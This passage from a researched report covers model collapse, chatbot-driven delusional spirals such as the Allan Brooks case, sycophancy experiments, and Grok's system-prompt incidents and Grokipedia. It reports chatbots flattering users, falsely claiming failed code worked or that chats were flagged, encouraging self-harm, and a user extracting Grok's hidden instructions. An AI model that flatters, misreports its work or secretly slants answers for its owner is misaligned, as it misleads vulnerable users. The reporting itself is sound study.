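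It is hard to choose the weights without knowing exactly who listens to whom. If the AI updates slowly enough, some range of weights improves learning across a wide class of networks. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that no such range exists if the AI updates too fast, because it is then learning from opinions it has just shaped. Smaller aggregators, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improved learning in every environment the researchers considered. Replacing them with a single global aggregator made beliefs worse on at least one topic.

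That supports having several specialised sources, though it assumes that each one draws mainly on people who know its subject. The model probably also overstates the harm from feedback, since nobody in it learns anything new from the world after the first round. But a chatbot that searches the web can pick up new text without retraining, so it may behave like a fast updater even if its maker releases new models slowly.

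### AI models that learn from AI models

Language models can lose knowledge by learning from one another, a problem known as model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described how rare content disappears first when each generation trains on the previous one's output. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) explains why this happens in a very simple case.

Le trained a program that predicts each word from the two before it on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each program then wrote the training text for the next, for 12 generations. A word that appears once in 30,000 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the next sample of that size, and once it is missing, no later program can write it. By the end, the text had lost four-fifths of its rare words and included passages like "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected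 i hybrids, kept". A formula that biologists use to calculate how rare genes disappear by chance predicted the losses almost exactly.

Le repeated the test with OPT-125m, a small language model, in the same setting as Shumailov and colleagues. Adding some human text to every generation stopped the decline in both cases:

| Text used to train each generation | Rare words left, simple program (12 generations) | Rare words left, OPT-125m (10 generations) |
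|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 59% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 69% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 81% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 89% |

OPT-125m probably held up better because every generation restarted from a copy that had already learned from a large body of human writing.

These tests discard the old text at each step. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that models avoid collapse if developers keep the original human data and add synthetic data to it. Le also found that no rare words disappeared when the simple program trained on all earlier text, although the program still became somewhat worse at predicting human writing. Companies have little reason to discard text they already hold, so the worst results are a poor guide to current training.

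An archive of old text can protect against the loss of rare knowledge, but someone still has to find out what has changed since it was written. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and had some of them move between generations of OPT-125m. When each model continued from its predecessor with 30% fresh text, the models gave the right city 65% of the time if nobody moved. When 40% of people moved between generations, accuracy fell to 28%, and the models named a former city for another 21% of people. Models trained only on current text were right about 53% of the time and named a former city at most 3% of the time.

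Filtering out bad synthetic text can backfire as well. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most probable, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when the half was chosen at random. Text to which a model gives a low probability may be an error or an uncommon fact, and people can only tell which by checking it against the world.

It is also hard to know which text is original. *RAG Collapse* (2026) finds that when chatbots look up documents before answering, their answers collapse if they wrote those documents themselves. It points out that a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made, then writes the article herself, still passes on the chatbot's list. Software that detects AI-written prose would not flag her article. Writers copied each other's lists before chatbots existed, but AI makes this much easier.

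### When fewer people find things out

Fresh data has to come from people who investigate things themselves, and a good chatbot gives them less reason to do so. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could damage a community's shared knowledge. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a case learns about both, and what she learns about the disease helps everyone. But she has no incentive to consider that benefit to others when deciding how much to study. If an AI system tells her enough about the patient, she studies less, and the community loses what she would have learned about the disease.

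If X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, it changes from one period to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{X_t+G_t}+\Sigma^2$$

where G is what people's effort adds and Σ² is how much the world changes. If X starts at 1, Σ² is 0.25 and nobody makes any effort, X falls to 0.8, then 0.67, then 0.57.

Falling general knowledge also makes effort less rewarding, because in this model facts about a patient are useless to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort makes people cut effort by more than 4%, a community with too little general knowledge declines towards zero, and a sufficiently accurate AI makes this inevitable from any starting point. If people respond less sharply, this collapse doesn't happen, but more accurate AI still lowers the long-run level of general knowledge, and past a certain accuracy it leaves people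 worse off overall.

The MIT Stone Center, which issued the working paper, describes a possible two-phase remedy, with a temporary moratorium on AI that gives this kind of personal advice followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. That would be a drastic policy to base on a paper that has not been peer-reviewed, and much depends on whether real people respond to a falling reward as sharply as the trap requires. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties may keep people working even when the reward falls. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves note that compulsory medical training has this effect.

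Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's people are identical and its generations never overlap, and argues that adding older people would change its main results about stability. The basic version also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge, which is already hard to defend, since the paper itself cites AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI generates some knowledge of its own, a collapse reduces a community's knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

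Some evidence suggests that the first step is happening. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found activity fell on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as people turned to chatbots, and that found a similar pattern on Wikipedia. But the site may have already answered some of the missing questions, so the fall in activity could overstate the loss of knowledge.

Le's version of the problem has simpler assumptions and a less bleak result. A right answer is worth 1 point. People can find out a fact for themselves, which always works but uses up 0.3 points, or ask an AI model, which uses up none. Finding out leaves them with 0.7 points, so they switch to asking the AI as long as it is right more than 70% of the time. They then write down what it told them, the next model learns from that, and accuracy falls until it reaches 70%. People end up no better off than they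 were without the AI, a result known as Rogers' paradox after a 1988 model of social learning. If 5% of facts change between models and the AI writes none of the training text directly, about 12% of people have to keep finding out facts for themselves to hold accuracy at 70%.

The paradox is weaker if some people find learning easier than others. If the effort of learning is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and the AI writes 30% of the training text, the AI's accuracy settles at 81%. The average person's net benefit is then 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI, and the people who find learning hardest gain the most.

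Checking the AI's answers helps more. If a check costs 0.05 and people find out for themselves whenever an answer fails, the average person gets about 0.93, even when learning costs everyone the same. What they write is then correct, so later models improve too. Le has tested this only in simulations where checks are never wrong. The advantage disappears once a check costs 0.21 or more, and deleting a reference source or putting it behind a paywall raises that cost.

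## People drawn into delusion by long chatbot conversations

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the mathematical discovery they were working on was real. It reassured him every time, but the discovery was not real. Brooks was 47, had no history of mental illness and had never finished high school. He spent about 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days, and later gave the whole transcript to The New York Times. DT Next also carries the newspaper's report, under the title *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

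### How the belief grew

After his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about the digits of pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number, and the conversation moved on to physics. He said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for the newspaper, thought the answers turned from fairly accurate to flattering at this point.

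Eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional and, according to Futurism, asked it to be honest. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci.

Brooks still wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs to test whether the new mathematics could break the encryption that protects payments. The programs made little headway, but ChatGPT told him they had succeeded. The newspaper had the mathematician Terence Tao look at the formulas and programs, and they did not persuade him. Brooks didn't have the training to see what was wrong.

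Brooks now believed he had found a threat to the world's computers. He wrote to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him. In the echo chambers Nguyen describes, leaders explain away outsiders' reactions in a similar way.

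Brooks also showed parts of the conversation to Louis, his best friend of 20 years, who replied that he might be onto something. But what Louis knew of the discovery came from ChatGPT, so by Goldman's test his agreement added almost no evidence. Brooks may also have thought that people at OpenAI were checking the conversation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their exchanges to the company (Nolan, 2025, *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, on Fortune's Chinese site).

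### What ended it

Brooks kept writing to experts, and nobody answered. Michigan Public (2026) reported that this silence first made him doubt the work. He asked ChatGPT again whether it was all a hallucination, and it said the work was sound. He then described the project to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used for work, which put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. He took this answer back to ChatGPT, which said after a long argument that none of it was real.

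The New York Times concluded that Gemini had helped Brooks because he gave it the whole fantastic story in his first message, instead of building it up over weeks. The newspaper also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 short stretches of his ChatGPT transcript, each under 20 messages, and had them write the next reply. Wherever they joined the conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had. For example, when Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

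A fresh conversation with ChatGPT might therefore have worked too, but starting fresh was getting harder because in February 2025 OpenAI had added a memory feature, on by default, that carries material from old conversations into new ones.

Gemini was also a limited check on Brooks's beliefs, because it had only his description to go on. It was presumably judging by how rarely such claims turn out to be true, which is a good way to reject a false discovery but would also reject most real ones. A mathematician who read the formulas could have told the difference, and Brooks had spent weeks trying to find one.

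### What 19 people's transcripts contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many belonged to a support group for such users. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user describing suicidal thoughts. They used a Gemini model to label every message, then compared 560 of its labels with their own. Its labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time.

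Nine of the 19 transcripts involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The researchers report signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, but the caption to their chart, which averages participants' individual rates, gives more than 70%.

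Both numbers are weaker evidence against chatbots than they seem. One of the six codes for sycophancy is summarising what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. The study had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots at length and came to no harm, so it can't show how unusual 80% is.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, but people who were already attached may have both talked longer and drawn more affection from the chatbot.

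The chatbot's replies to people in crisis are more alarming, even without a comparison group. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

### Whether newer models do better

Most of those conversations took place with GPT-4o, the model whose update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how other models would have replied, using 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 of these users. The researchers gave each model the transcript up to one of the user's messages, collected its reply, then moved on to the user's next message in the original transcript. Another model, GPT-5.1, checked each reply for 16 behaviours. Four of these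 count as delusional: endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, claiming impossible abilities and talking about awakening or emergence.

| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies but scored far lower when run again. Moore and colleagues had deliberately picked stretches where the chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt was likely to look better. The rerun also lacked the real product's memory and hidden instructions. GPT-5.4's 15.6% is therefore best compared with GPT-4o's 50.3% on the rerun, and may be lower than a chatbot would score in everyday use.

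A later release date or a larger size doesn't guarantee a better model. OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o before they got better. Within Anthropic's Claude family, the large Opus 4.7 expressed affection or claimed a special bond in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the small Haiku 4.5. The test also included Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no models later than these.

Chatbots behaved worse in longer conversations. Adding 100 earlier messages raised their rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tests its chatbot only on short exchanges will miss this. However, each model in the test was continuing a conversation that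 another model had led astray, and might never have produced such a conversation itself.

Chatbots can also respond badly to signs of psychosis in short exchanges. According to PsyPost, psychiatric researchers wrote 79 prompts reflecting five symptoms of psychosis and sent them to GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers, quoted in Psychiatric News, concluded that every version gave unsuitable or only partly suitable replies at a rate they considered unacceptable in a clinic.

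### How often it happens

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading about "AI psychosis" in the news. He says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that the wave never came.

Hospital records also suggest that severe cases are rare. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 215,712 mental-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026. They searched the records of those with a psychotic disorder for mentions of AI, then read the notes. They judged that using a chatbot had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of all the mental-health patients. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode.

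The percentage depends on the denominator. Only patients with a psychotic disorder could be among the 28, but the 215,712 include people treated for anything from insomnia to depression. If 5% of them had a psychotic disorder, which is an invented figure, the rate among those with a disorder of this kind would be about 0.26%, or 20 times as high.

Bergson and colleagues say their estimate fits with OpenAI's finding that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency in a given week. Both rates are small, but they have little else in common. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of an emergency from any cause, and its rate is five times higher. The New York Times reported 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, and 0.07% of them would be 490,000 people.

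Medical notes probably miss many cases, because a patient has to seek care, a clinician has to ask about chatbots, and someone has to write down the answer. The therapist Brooks saw afterwards did not think he was psychotic, so he would not have met Vanderbilt's criteria. A search of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients' records in Denmark, which PsyPost reported, had similar limits. It found 38 patients (about 0.07%) whose notes suggested that a chatbot had harmed their mental health, though not all of them had delusions.

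Clinicians who answered a New York Times survey described a more serious problem. One psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health). That is a quarter as many as the records search found across the whole medical centre in more than three years. Either the search missed many cases, or such patients were unusually likely to see that psychologist. Clinicians who have seen a striking case are also more likely to answer a survey.

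### Whether the chatbot is the cause

A person who is becoming manic may sleep little, have grand ideas and talk to anyone who will listen. If a chatbot is available at 3 a.m., she will probably talk to it, and her transcript will look much like that of someone a chatbot has driven into mania. Nobody can tell from a transcript alone what would have happened without the chatbot.

Experts disagreed even about Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, read hundreds of pages of his transcript and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She described the chatbot as an accelerant and thought his regular cannabis use also contributed. Brooks disputed the role of cannabis, saying he had smoked it for decades without trouble.

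Raters in the Vanderbilt study thought chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. In another six, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication. This suggests that chatbots mostly worsen illness that is already there or just beginning, although the raters relied on brief notes and a scale that nobody has validated clinically.

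The high number of first episodes may be because people are especially vulnerable early in an illness, as Bergson and colleagues suggest, or because staff ask more questions about a first episode than a later one. The timing of the cases is also weak evidence. Twenty-four of the 28 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period covers more than half of the study, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

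Combining chat transcripts with medical histories would provide better evidence, because it would show whether symptoms appeared before or after heavy chatbot use. Neither kind of record can establish this alone. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by researchers at UCSF and Stanford to combine the two.

### The objection to "AI psychosis"

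Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that "AI psychosis" is a misnomer. Some researchers define it so broadly that it would cover a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more after using a chatbot. The term also groups conditions that need different treatment, such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, just because the delusions are about AI. Machines have featured in delusions for centuries. James Tilly Matthews, whose case a doctor published in 1810, believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

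They also object to the term "AI-induced psychosis" because, like "job loss psychosis", it suggests a single cause, when most mental illness has several. They argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people, there would be far more cases by now. That is a good argument against a large effect on the average user, but a weaker one against a large effect on a few, since a drug can cause a serious reaction in only one patient in 10,000.

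The label may also harm people by making them too ashamed to tell anyone about their conversations. Nielsen and Osler grant that it is politically useful, because a frightening term pressures companies to make their products safer. The researchers who studied the 19 transcripts prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom instead of a diagnosis.

Even "delusion" may be too strong a word for Brooks's belief under the DSM-5 definition, because he repeatedly looked for conflicting evidence and gave up the belief soon after he got some. His main problem was that he looked in the wrong place. Many people who would never receive a diagnosis could make the same mistake, so counts of psychosis are a poor measure of how many people chatbots mislead.

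### People prefer the chatbot that agrees with them

Experiments can establish causes that transcripts cannot, but researchers can only use them to study milder effects. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared people who got advice about personal conflicts from a sycophantic model with people who got it from a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict, yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, since their participants came from a broad population.

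A quarrel rarely has one correct answer, so it is debatable whether the model misled these people or just took their side. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) examined belief more directly by studying political topics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but thought the disagreeing one was heavily biased.

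Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of flattery and facts, and found that a one-sided choice of facts changed people's views, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. This matches the results for the factual bot in the formal model of spirals. A company could therefore remove the compliments and leave most of the harm in place.

People have other reasons to keep using an agreeable chatbot. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Several could not afford therapy, and others did not want to burden their friends. Participants said the chatbots helped them but also gave one-sided validation, and many kept using them even though they recognised the risk. A warning label is unlikely to help someone much if they already know the risk and have nobody else to talk to.

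### When a chatbot argues back

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation by answering that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

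This result seems to conflict with what happened to Brooks, but the conditions were very different. The researchers had instructed the model to disagree, the conversation was short, and the model received the whole belief at the start. Gemini was in a similar position when Brooks told it his story. The participants were also not in a mental-health crisis, so the result doesn't show that arguing with a chatbot would help someone with psychosis.

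Most of the effect seems to come from the evidence. *Just the Facts*, a follow-up by the same researchers, varied the model's instructions and found that it had little success when it had to persuade people without using facts. This is encouraging because it suggests that people who believe conspiracy theories will often respond to a good answer to their own reasons. But few of them would look for one if they share the preference that Rathje and colleagues found for a chatbot that agrees with its user.

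Conversations with a chatbot can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had people discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the researchers removed the model's safeguards and told it to argue for the theory, it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The people who write a chatbot's instructions can therefore decide which way it pushes its users, who usually don't see those instructions.

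## Grok and Grokipedia: one owner for the assistant and its encyclopedia

The people who write those instructions for Grok work for Elon Musk. His company xAI makes the chatbot, became the parent company of the social network X in March 2025, and runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Anyone who doubts an answer from Grok and looks it up in Grokipedia is checking one of Musk's products against another. The second answer adds little by Goldman's test, because whatever distorted the first could have distorted both.

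### Where an owner can change the answers

An owner can change what a model tends to claim by changing its training data, for example by dropping a newspaper or adding an encyclopedia. This is slow and expensive, and nobody can predict exactly which answers will change. Fine-tuning is quicker and more precise. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning shifted models' political leanings.

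The owner can change a chatbot's behaviour even faster through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. An employee can change a line in minutes, and the next person to ask a question gets the new behaviour. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and the owner can decide which results they use.

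Users can sometimes get a chatbot to print its system prompt, and some chatbots display their searches as they run them. Fine-tuning is harder for outsiders to check because it leaves them nothing to read. They can only question the model and guess why it answers as it does.

### What happened to Grok in 2025

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, an X user asked it who spread the most disinformation on the platform and told it to print its instructions. According to eWeek, the instructions included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credited screenshots of the exchange to a user known as Wyatt Walls, who also got Grok to break the rule briefly and criticise both men.

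Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the order and said an employee had added it without asking anyone. According to Fortune (2025), he said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. The prompt also barred Grok from displaying its instructions, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against printing them by accident, an explanation The Decoder (2025) doubted.

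Grok could obey the February order without writing anything false, by answering from real sources and leaving out those critical of two men. Chandra and colleagues' factual bot similarly misleads people by choosing which true reports to present.

In the next incident, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For several hours the account answered harmless questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about an organised campaign to kill white people there. This time nobody had to extract the prompt to notice the change, because the replies were public and obviously off topic.

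xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific answer on a political subject. The change had somehow skipped the company's normal code review, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Gizmodo thought the statement raised more questions than it answered, starting with who had done it. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reported. Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust around this time, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

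In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on X, days before xAI launched Grok 4, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. After the launch, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. In *Grok*, the independent researcher Willison (2025) described asking it to name, in one word, whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok displays its searches, so he could see that on his first attempt it searched X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

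Willison also recorded the explanation xAI gave on 15 July. When asked what it thought, Grok 4 reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but was made by xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". This explains why Grok 4 repeated the name, but not the posts that came before its launch. xAI changed the prompts to fix both problems and put the details on GitHub.

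Grok 4's searches for Musk's views are harder to guard against than a rogue line in a prompt. Grok 4 had no official instruction to follow him, as The Decoder pointed out, so a person could have read its whole system prompt and still missed the problem. If xAI is right about the cause, an assistant may defer to its owner without being told to, just because it can tell who the owner is and he posts his opinions in public.

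Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted, however, that Grok often contradicted Musk, for example on immigration and transgender issues. xAI's own accounts are the only evidence outsiders have of who changed the prompt in February and May, and why. Even if both accounts are true, they show that one employee could alter what Grok told everyone on X.

### Why Musk wanted a rival to Wikipedia

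On 29 September 2025 David Sacks, an investor and an ally of President Trump, posted on X that Wikipedia was "hopelessly biased". He complained that left-wing activists guarded its biographies and fought reasonable corrections. He said the bias mattered more because Google often lists Wikipedia first and AI companies train their models on it. Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025) reports that Musk announced Grokipedia in his reply. Musk had already accused Wikipedia of propaganda and urged people to stop donating to it, according to Castanet's *Elon Musk launches Grokipedia to compete with online encyclopedia Wikipedia*. He said he wanted an open collection of all knowledge, with copies in orbit and on the Moon and Mars.

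Part of this case holds up. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that earlier research found Wikipedia neutral on the whole but less so on politics. Sacks's point about training is also reasonable, since an error in a source that many chatbots learn from can reach people who never open that source. A second encyclopedia would be valuable if somebody compiled it independently, for the same reason that a second measurement of unemployment would be.

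Much of Grokipedia was adapted from Wikipedia. Musk said that programmers had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete". The site opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, and Triedman and Mantzarlis (*What did Elon change?*, 2025) had downloaded 883,858 of them by 30 October. Of these, 56% carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia, whose licence permits this.

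They then cut the articles into short passages, used a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared these with the numbers for the matching Wikipedia articles. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the others. These scores measure similarity in meaning, so 0.90 does not mean that Grok copied 90% of the words. Some passages were identical, though, even in articles without the notice. Grokipedia's entry on an Indian power station repeats Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

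### Who can correct it

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. xAI has not published its guidelines for reviewing suggestions, according to *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA* (Espinosa Wang, 2026).

At first, Grok decided on the typical suggestion in about three minutes, and it accepted 76.5% of factual corrections. IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?* describes how Nuseir Yassin, a video maker, found a 10,000-word article about himself in January 2026. He judged it 95% accurate, but it said he was divorced when he had never married. He was impressed that he could ask for a correction without "begging an anonymous editor".

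Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits on or about 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, suggested an uncontroversial update to test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. The update said that Musk's rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, and Grok left it undecided. The researchers then examined 34,519 pages that had received suggestions and found 13,002 suggestions waiting and no decision from the previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the stoppage and found no change in the text.

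The record of earlier corrections was unreliable too. xAI appears to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia on 14 March, which broke the links between old suggestions and the passages they referred to. The site then relabelled many approved edits as rejected. For example, nine of the ten edits approved in launch week for the article on the actress Prunella Scales later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. A public feed of edits had also disappeared by March.

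*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that editing resumed in late September. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's entry on himself. He counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words and none in Wikipedia's 700-word entry. The Grokipedia entry carried a label saying that Grok had fact-checked it. Grok had apparently invented only seven of the errors. A separate article merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name.

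Adair thinks Wikipedia could still learn from Grokipedia, because the AI is good at finding details in obscure places and can add balance. He notes that his own Wikipedia entry contains no criticism of his work. But one biography is too small a sample to estimate the error rate of Grokipedia, which had more than 6 million articles by August, according to its home page.

The cause of the five-month stoppage is unclear. In August DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project. Either way, the effect on a person whose biography contained a falsehood was the same as if xAI had deliberately refused to correct it. She had nobody else to ask, because xAI hosts the site, pays for it, owns the model that writes the articles and decides who may correct them.

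### Sources and slant

Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared what the two encyclopedias cite, using Wikipedia editors' ratings of sources and a set of scores that combines expert ratings of news sites.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia's editors rate "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they rate "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
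| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations to sites scoring 0.6 or more out of 1 in the expert ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Musk might fairly object that Wikipedia's editors wrote the list behind the first four rows, and that Triedman works part-time as a contractor for an arm of Wikipedia's parent foundation. But the fifth row doesn't depend on the editors' opinions, and it shows the same pattern. Grokipedia also cites about twice as many sources overall, which by itself makes an article more likely to contain a bad one. Grokipedia had 42 citations to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, a trivial share of its total, while Wikipedia had none. But 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

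Larry Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, traced several factual errors to bad sources and found that Grok lacked the judgement to choose between conflicting ones. Sanger co-founded Wikipedia but has become one of its critics, so he had little reason to be harsh on a rival.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* reviews earlier comparisons of the two encyclopedias' political slant, which covered 6 and 395 pairs of articles. They found that both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* itself audits 1,394 pairs.

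To find the cause of the difference, Koch and Posztos analyzed the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a program estimated how likely its author was to support conservatives or liberals. They averaged the difference between the two estimates over each article to get its lean. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia begins the same sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which raises the program's estimate of the probability that a conservative wrote it from almost 0 to almost 1.

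In February 2026, Grokipedia's version was further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats. That looks like favouritism until one takes account of how the politicians vote. For the 1,022 who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos used a standard score that places members from left to right by their votes. They found that

$$\text{Grokipedia's lean}-\text{Wikipedia's lean}\approx 0.067+0.227\times\text{score}$$

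where a positive result means that Grokipedia is further right. A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves right by about 0.18. The two terms cancel at a score of about −0.3, so politicians more liberal than that move left. Grokipedia therefore exaggerates differences in both directions, on top of a small general shift to the right.

Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would, which would be a kind of sycophancy towards the article's subject. They also tested whether the articles reflected Musk's own preferences. In races where his political fund had spent at least $100,000, articles on 27 Republicans moved right by 0.172 on average, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without his money. The difference could easily be chance. The test was too small to rule out modest favouritism, and the program cannot distinguish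 taking a side from describing a politician's positions, but the result is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the owner rewards his allies.

### Other companies' chatbots

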